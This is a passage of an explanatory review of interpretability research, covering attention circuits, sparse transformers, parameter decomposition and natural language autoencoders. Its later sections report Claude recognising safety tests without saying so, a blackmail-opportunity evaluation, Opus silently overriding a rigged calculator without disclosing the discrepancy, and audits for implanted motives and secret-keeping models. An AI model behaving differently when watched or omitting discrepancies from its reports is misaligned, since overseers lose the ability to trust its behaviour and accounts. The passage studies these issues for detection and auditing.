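Kamath and colleagues used this on a question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The old graph showed only that Haiku answered B because of the letter B in the prompt. The new one showed that certain heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening that feature on option B and strengthening it on another option shifted Haiku's answer.

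A score does not fully explain a head's attention, because tokens compete for it. Researchers still have to look by hand for the reasons the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP blocks were no longer simple multiplications and may hold only for the prompt studied.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a preliminary study that explained Haiku's behavior mainly in terms of attention. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku answered them all correctly. They then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129), about what random guessing would give. If Haiku had reliably chosen the wrong option, accuracy would have been close to zero.

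The researchers considered three explanations:

- Haiku might no longer represent which answer is correct. This was wrong in most cases, because the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option for about 93% of the questions.
- The heads might still select the correct answer, with a later step reversing it. This was also wrong, because the heads themselves often attended to the incorrect option.
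- Features related to refusal might interfere with the heads. The evidence supported this explanation.

One feature, normally active when Claude detects a harmful request and offers an alternative, interacts with features for harmful phrases and lowers the attention scores. In one head, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. When the researchers steered against only this feature, accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same result by changing only its effect on the queries of some heads in the middle layers, which is good evidence that the interference happens there.

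This account is incomplete, however. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy, as it should have if harmful phrases there were the whole problem. Making the incorrect option seem more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in unexplained ways. The base model, from before Haiku was trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training created this mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

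### Tracing other models and agents

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose a way to split the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few readable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. The new version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90% of the influence through attention. The altered model is easier to trace, but tracing it doesn't explain the original.

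Transcoders have improved slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares designs by their replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error term. With about 360 active features per token, its new design scored 0.617 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for transcoders trained separately for each layer. Even with the new design, more than a third of the influence came from error terms.

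Researchers may not always need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found them much better than neurons on every measure they tried, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. In its tests, one family of published transcoders scored higher than neurons when only 10 to 100 units were active, but another kind did not. The paper also used neurons to trace features related to distress in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as those made of autoencoder features.

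Language models can now do some of the grouping that took people hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a model to group the features in a graph using their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers already knew what that step should be, so this was easier than explaining an unfamiliar behaviour. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had another model pick out interesting ones for people to review.

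Other groups have extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that accepts images, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images by removing noise in steps, and builds a separate graph for each step it examines. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder circuits to study planning in other language models. They count a rhyme as planned only if the model represents the word before writing it and that representation affects whether the word appears, as summarised in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

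A model produces each token in a separate run, so investigators have to connect many graphs to explain its written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into one graph per sentence to find reasoning that does not match the computation behind it.

Agents are harder still, because each action changes what the model reads next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model as it used live websites. They gave the model a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type in a search box that didn't exist. They used patching, probes and sparse autoencoders instead of attribution graphs, but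 the difficulties they met would affect any attempt to find a circuit.

A probe could partly predict these mistakes before the model began to write. It scored an invalid action higher than a valid one about 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid, but it lost much of its effect when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. Changing the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the invalid actions.

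Patching usually requires two prompts that differ in one controlled way, like the sentences about Mary and John. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

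## Weight-sparse transformers and the objection that opacity is a design choice

Researchers use attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to explain networks that were trained without regard for readability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that explaining a model after training is the wrong approach for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She thinks developers should build models that people can understand from the start, and that they often use black boxes unnecessarily. If language models don't need to be black boxes either, their opacity is a design choice.

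### Rudin's evidence

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, the following rules are about as accurate:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
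3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found this list by minimising

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the share of mistakes by at least one percentage point. A judge can see at once what the rules leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Errors are also likely on long forms. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

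However, COMPAS is a poor example of a system too complicated to understand, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it.

Her other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the best and worst algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

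Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. But according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, most people who use machine learning never try to create an interpretable model.

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of missed payments. Rudin limits her strongest claim to data of this kind. A language model receives only tokens and must learn which of their features matter. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the models researchers traditionally designed to be readable, such as decision trees and linear models, were small or medium-sized.

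Rudin accepts that neural networks are much better than older methods at recognising images. Her example of an interpretable network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues adapted to make it. But the readable comparison happens in an extra layer at the end, and ordinary layers still compute that layer's inputs.

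Her criticism of explanations added after training does apply to language models. An explanation that always agreed with the original model could replace it. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when. Anthropic's replacement models, for example, often disagree with the originals.

Julius Adebayo, who runs the start-up Guide Labs, writes in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) that current AI systems are opaque "precisely because of the way they are built". To test this objection, someone has to build a language model differently and see what it can do.

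### Training a transformer with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most parameters are exactly zero. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every parameter has some effect. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, which makes 4,096 connections. In the sparsest of the new models, only about one parameter in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has just a few connections. Gao and colleagues hoped this would discourage the model from spreading a concept over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests dense models do.

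Each training step begins with the usual small change to the parameters. The program then keeps the entries in each weight matrix that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every entry at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training. The researchers also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

The models, most of which had eight layers, were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a program. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel in an attention head or the residual stream) a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text. They then ran a second round of training to find the fewest nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability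 of about 86% for the right answer.

Researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that was equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

### Closing a quotation mark

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

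1. At the opening mark, an early MLP block activates two neurons. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. It therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

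If the head's score is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens, the opening mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95.

This explanation goes down to individual parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 consisted of whole attention heads. The sparse model's circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to different things.

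Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability had the same problem with long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

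The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They also concede that their work does not meet a stricter standard, which would require being able to replace each irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average.

### What readability costs

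Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion when the useful numbers are scattered. Gao and colleagues argue that even chips built for sparse models could not close the gap entirely, because they would need extra space for wiring. Better training methods could still reduce the computing needed.

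If the same ratio held for Olmo 3 Think, which cost $2.75 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion to train, and 100 to 1,000 times as much to run. Some companies could afford that, but nobody knows how to build a sparse model of that size. Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

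At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it more readable but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of non-zero parameters improves both readability and capability, because those parameters can be placed among more possible connections. Even so, Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to use this method to build a readable model as capable as the best dense ones.

They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

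The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as the smallest Pythia.

Other researchers have changed the architecture instead. In *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026) enlarged a "white-box" model to 400 million parameters. Its calculations follow an explicit probabilistic model of words in context, and it beat standard transformers of the same size at filling in missing words. This is good evidence that a more principled design need not hurt performance, at least at this size. But knowing the purpose of each step in the design does not reveal what the model has learned.

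### A commercial model with concepts built in

In February 2026, Guide Labs released the 8 billion parameters of a much larger model, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls the first inherently interpretable language model. It has since offered a version that follows instructions, but only by invitation (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

Steerling has an extra stage between the transformer and its output. This stage describes the transformer's activations with about 33,000 "known" concepts, which have human labels, and about 100,000 "discovered" ones, which the model learned by itself. Whatever remains goes into a residual. The score for a possible token is

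Σ (strength of concept × its weight for that token) + contribution of the residual

so a user can see exactly how much each concept added, and can raise or lower a concept to change the output. To train the known concepts, Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens of text automatically.

Together, the two kinds of concepts make up over 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Steerling scores higher on average than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, puts its average score within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not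 grow with scale.

This is the best evidence that a developer can make a model somewhat more readable without giving up much. A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The formula partly answers this objection, since the concepts determine most of each score. But a concept labelled "clinical tone" might also carry other information that helps with prediction, which would make the label misleading.

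The more serious limitation is that the concept stage contains only 4% of the model's parameters, and nearly all the others belong to a transformer that Guide Labs has not explained. If Steerling completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its concept stage might show that concepts for Texas and capital cities made "Austin" more likely, but not how the transformer linked Dallas to Texas. Rudin's bird classifier has the same weakness.

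### Splitting up the parameters of an existing model

Developers can also keep the capable model they have and try to divide its parameters into simpler parts. This is called parameter decomposition. Each part is usually a piece of one weight matrix that is defined by two patterns, v and u. When the matrix receives a list x, the piece computes

(v · x) u

which means that it measures how much of pattern v is present and writes pattern u in proportion. Researchers make three demands of the pieces: they should add up to the original parameters, the model should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be simple.

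A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged shows why it is not enough for the pieces to add up to the original. The matrix can be split into one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second. It can also be split into a piece that writes the average of the numbers in both places and a piece that adds half their difference to the first place and subtracts it from the second. Both descriptions are exact. But if the matrix only ever receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first description needs only one piece for each input, while the second always needs both. Requiring few pieces per input therefore favours the copying description. The pieces must also be simple, because otherwise researchers could treat the whole model as a single piece.

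The method is new and was first applied to toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) found a version from earlier that year impractical because it needed too much computing and was too sensitive to its settings. Its improved version identified known mechanisms in slightly larger toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted this improved version to transformers and found pieces in GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

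In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply it to a full language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They added the stricter condition that the output should stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces is removed, wholly or in part. Suppose two pieces cancel each other's effect on the output. Removing only one would change the output a lot, so both count as needed, even though removing both would change nothing. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training a program searches for the most damaging ones.

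They ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needs about 205 for an average token. The loss depends on which pieces are running:

| Pieces running | Loss | Training computing recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column compares each version with the original at earlier points in its training. With only the needed pieces, the model does no better than the original did after 12% of its training. The pieces also fail under an attack that searches for the most harmful removal. After 20 steps of this search, the model's predictions differ from the original's by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical. After 160 steps they differ by 25 and have almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition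 has to survive every possible attack, but this one clearly isn't a complete account of the model.

It does avoid two problems of earlier methods. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas features from transcoders kept splitting. The method also works on attention, which attribution graphs originally left unexplained. In one layer, the researchers found a pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, that makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution stopped this in all those heads, so a study of any single head would have found only part of the mechanism. The researchers also edited the model's parameters by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions.

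The researchers write in their announcement post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that their results cast some doubt on circuits found by less demanding methods. They also consider parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, according to a recording of the post by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

Later tests do not support that. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method and a new one of their own to a single weight matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

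| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues were testing a rival's method and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would have. But even when they counted a piece as active only if the model clearly needed it, as Bushnaq and colleagues had, the results on the two larger models stayed near chance.

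Their own method links each piece to a feature of the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder would, and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their matrix on ordinary text. It drops the penalties that Bushnaq and colleagues used to make their pieces match the original parameters and withstand removal in any combination. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think the model is really made of them.

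Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. Among these they found pieces for most of the functions in the indirect-object circuit. Removing one pair from an S-inhibition head largely stopped the head from attending to the repeated name. Some pieces were too general. For example, they expected a piece for the token after "John" but found one for any token that follows a name. The largest model in any of these studies is Qwen3 8B, but only one of its matrices has been decomposed.

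### How much choice developers have

Rudin is largely right about bail and credit scores. She proposed a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. On her evidence, the law would require courts to stop using COMPAS. It would not affect the most capable language models, because nobody has built an interpretable model that matches them.

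Part of her argument still applies. Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were 16 times smaller. Equally capable models can therefore differ greatly in readability, and ordinary training does not favour the readable ones. At that small scale, a developer with enough computing power can choose the more readable model. At commercial scale, developers cannot yet build a model that is both as capable as the best and readable throughout. They can add a readable final stage, as Guide Labs did, or accept a much weaker model.

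They still choose where to use the models they have. A hospital that asked a language model to predict readmissions from a table of test results, without first trying a simple scoring system, would be choosing opacity in the way Rudin describes. Her weaker proposal would expose such cases by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Companies also decide how much to spend on research into readable models, so the present limit may last longer than it needs to.

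A readable model that matched Olmo 3 at a few times its cost would change this judgement, because a company that kept building opaque models would then be doing so by choice. A decomposition of an entire model of that size would have a similar effect if it held up when researchers removed the unneeded pieces in the most damaging combinations. Other evidence could strengthen the judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which would let researchers measure how quickly the circuits grow as the tasks get harder.

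## Natural language autoencoders and the turn to practical aims

Neither weight-sparse training nor parameter decomposition yet works on a whole model of commercial size. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that works on its commercial models but has a more modest aim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to describe its activations in English.

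### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The model under study, called the target, does not change. For each activation, the steps are:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its residual stream at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They rescale this list of numbers, h, to a length of 1.
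2. They give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a concept. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and they replace its initial list of numbers with a scaled-up copy of h.
3. The verbaliser writes an explanation, z, which consists of four or five short snippets and is less than 500 tokens long.
4. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the passage, and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
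5. A program calculates the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The smaller it is, the better the explanation counts as being.

A sparse autoencoder makes the same round trip, but with a list of features in the middle instead of a paragraph of English.

Training the reconstructor is straightforward because a program can calculate how each parameter affects the distance. This doesn't work for the verbaliser, which affects the distance only through its choice of words, and a word can't change gradually from "rabbit" to "mouse". The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning. In their work on open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that gave the closest reconstructions.

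They report the results as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The reward does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. They concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since the verbaliser starts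 by imitating one model's guesses about another.

The researchers also checked the finished explanations for a private code by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the meaning of the words.

### What the explanations revealed

The researchers returned to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", now with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time and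 produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This experiment might only show that adding a direction related to mice makes a model write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus answered 42. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, changing only "reward" to "penalty", and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions. Opus gave odd numbers much more often. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter what Opus does, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through the service Anthropic sells to the public.

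The explanations were more useful in investigating a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user's only apparent clue, the word "vodka". The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This evidence is convincing because it doesn't depend on the explanations being accurate.

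Anthropic mainly uses the method to check whether Claude recognises a safety test without saying so. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

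Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they moved in the expected direction. When they steered Opus towards or away from awareness of being tested, the measured awareness rose or fell on all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise. These results are good reasons to trust comparisons between tests. But the percentages themselves depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, the method also found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing.

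The method also helps with audits. An AI auditor that used it found a model's implanted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it may have supplied some of the answer from its own parameters.

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation to train and run. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the first stage. Each explanation of an activation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take five million, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical.

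### Oracles that answer questions

An investigator who already knows what to look for can use an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs in December 2025, five months before Anthropic's autoencoders. At each placeholder in the question, they add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

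h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

The oracles' training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone the model was told to adopt. In the second, it determined whether a text had some property, such as positive sentiment. In the third, which needs no human labels, it predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took ten hours on one H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

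The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On a task where models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text output did better than the oracle. The most successful methods of that kind had the model complete a message beginning "The secret is".

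These tests matter because an oracle could otherwise succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the passage from an activation and then answering the question from the reconstructed text. Text inversion cannot reveal a secret word that is not in the passage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion as a reason that oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for it again by training models on invented biographies of 100 people. A model read only "My name is" and one of the names, and the oracle had to state that person's favourite food, sport and so on from the model's activations. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles had evidently extracted something that was not in the text,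 but the models trained on the biographies were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

Oracles also guess, and those built by Karvonen and colleagues often answer with little evidence because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one of these oracles why a model had answered a question about getting past electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names. A question gives an oracle a hint about what a plausible answer would look like, which a verbaliser doesn't get. An oracle agreeing that a model represents its user as Russian is therefore weaker evidence than a verbaliser mentioning Russian without being asked.

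### One linear map per layer

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, and it does not need a second language model.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the residual stream at the last layer would change if someone slightly changed each number at an earlier layer. The slopes vary with the text. Suppose that a small push in one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 0.9 in an article about sport, by 0.3 in a letter and not at all in a recipe. The average is 0.4, and the lens uses that figure everywhere. The researchers averaged over many positions in 1,000 passages to get one table, J, for each layer. They then calculate

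softmax(W norm(Jh))

where h is the activation, norm is the usual rescaling step, W holds the parameters that turn the last layer into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly to h, so it works less well in early layers, which represent things differently.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens in successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", although the answer appeared nowhere in the text Claude wrote.

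The researchers tested the lens by swapping concepts. When Claude had silently chosen soccer as its sport, they exchanged the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in its activations, and Claude reported rugby. Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split broader representations of the same concepts into the part that the lens can describe, which was only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the describable part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. So the describable part matters far more than its share of the variance suggests, at least for what Claude can report about itself.

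The lens outputs only a ranked list of tokens, so it cannot make up a story, but it has other faults. It covers only concepts that have a token of their own, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it describes no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. Because it uses an average slope, it can also be wrong for a particular text. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and gives little or no weight to the groups with poor readings. It combines the rest into a single table per layer, so it is still an average.

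### When a fluent description is false

Anyone can understand a natural language explanation, but it can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training.

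The reconstruction score does not rule out false details, and a false detail might even improve it. If the verbaliser tended to mention a white jacket whenever the text was amateur verse, the reconstructor could learn to use the jacket as a sign of amateur verse. The researchers' results fit this. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

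Explanations are more often right about the general theme of a text than about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more often true than claims that appear once. Researchers at Anthropic therefore read explanations for their themes.

They learned all this from claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that Claude is considering how to mislead a grader can't be checked that way. The same patterns may hold for such claims, but nobody has shown that they do. The best available checks come from other methods. In one case, researchers required Opus 4.6 to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, since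 features for numbers ending in 91 were active before Opus used the calculator and influenced its answer more than the feature for the calculator's result did.

An explanation describes what the activations represent at one point in the model, while the graph also showed how the earlier answer reached the later one. To state the algorithm, someone would still have to find out how Opus arrived at 491, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Haiku's sum of 36 and 59. A verbaliser can't show this, or which part of an activation led it to write what it wrote. It is itself a large language model that nobody can explain. Karvonen and colleagues similarly describe their oracles as trading mechanistic understanding for a simple way to ask questions.

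A verbaliser may also infer something that the target had not. The activations may contain information that the verbaliser cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden back door.

### Amodei's goal and the change of strategy

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people needed to understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that for decades the conventional wisdom had been that understanding them was impossible. He set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability would reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. Detecting problems doesn't require a full explanation of the model, just as a doctor can detect most illnesses without knowing how every cell works, but at the time Anthropic was pursuing this goal mainly by mapping the mechanisms inside its models.

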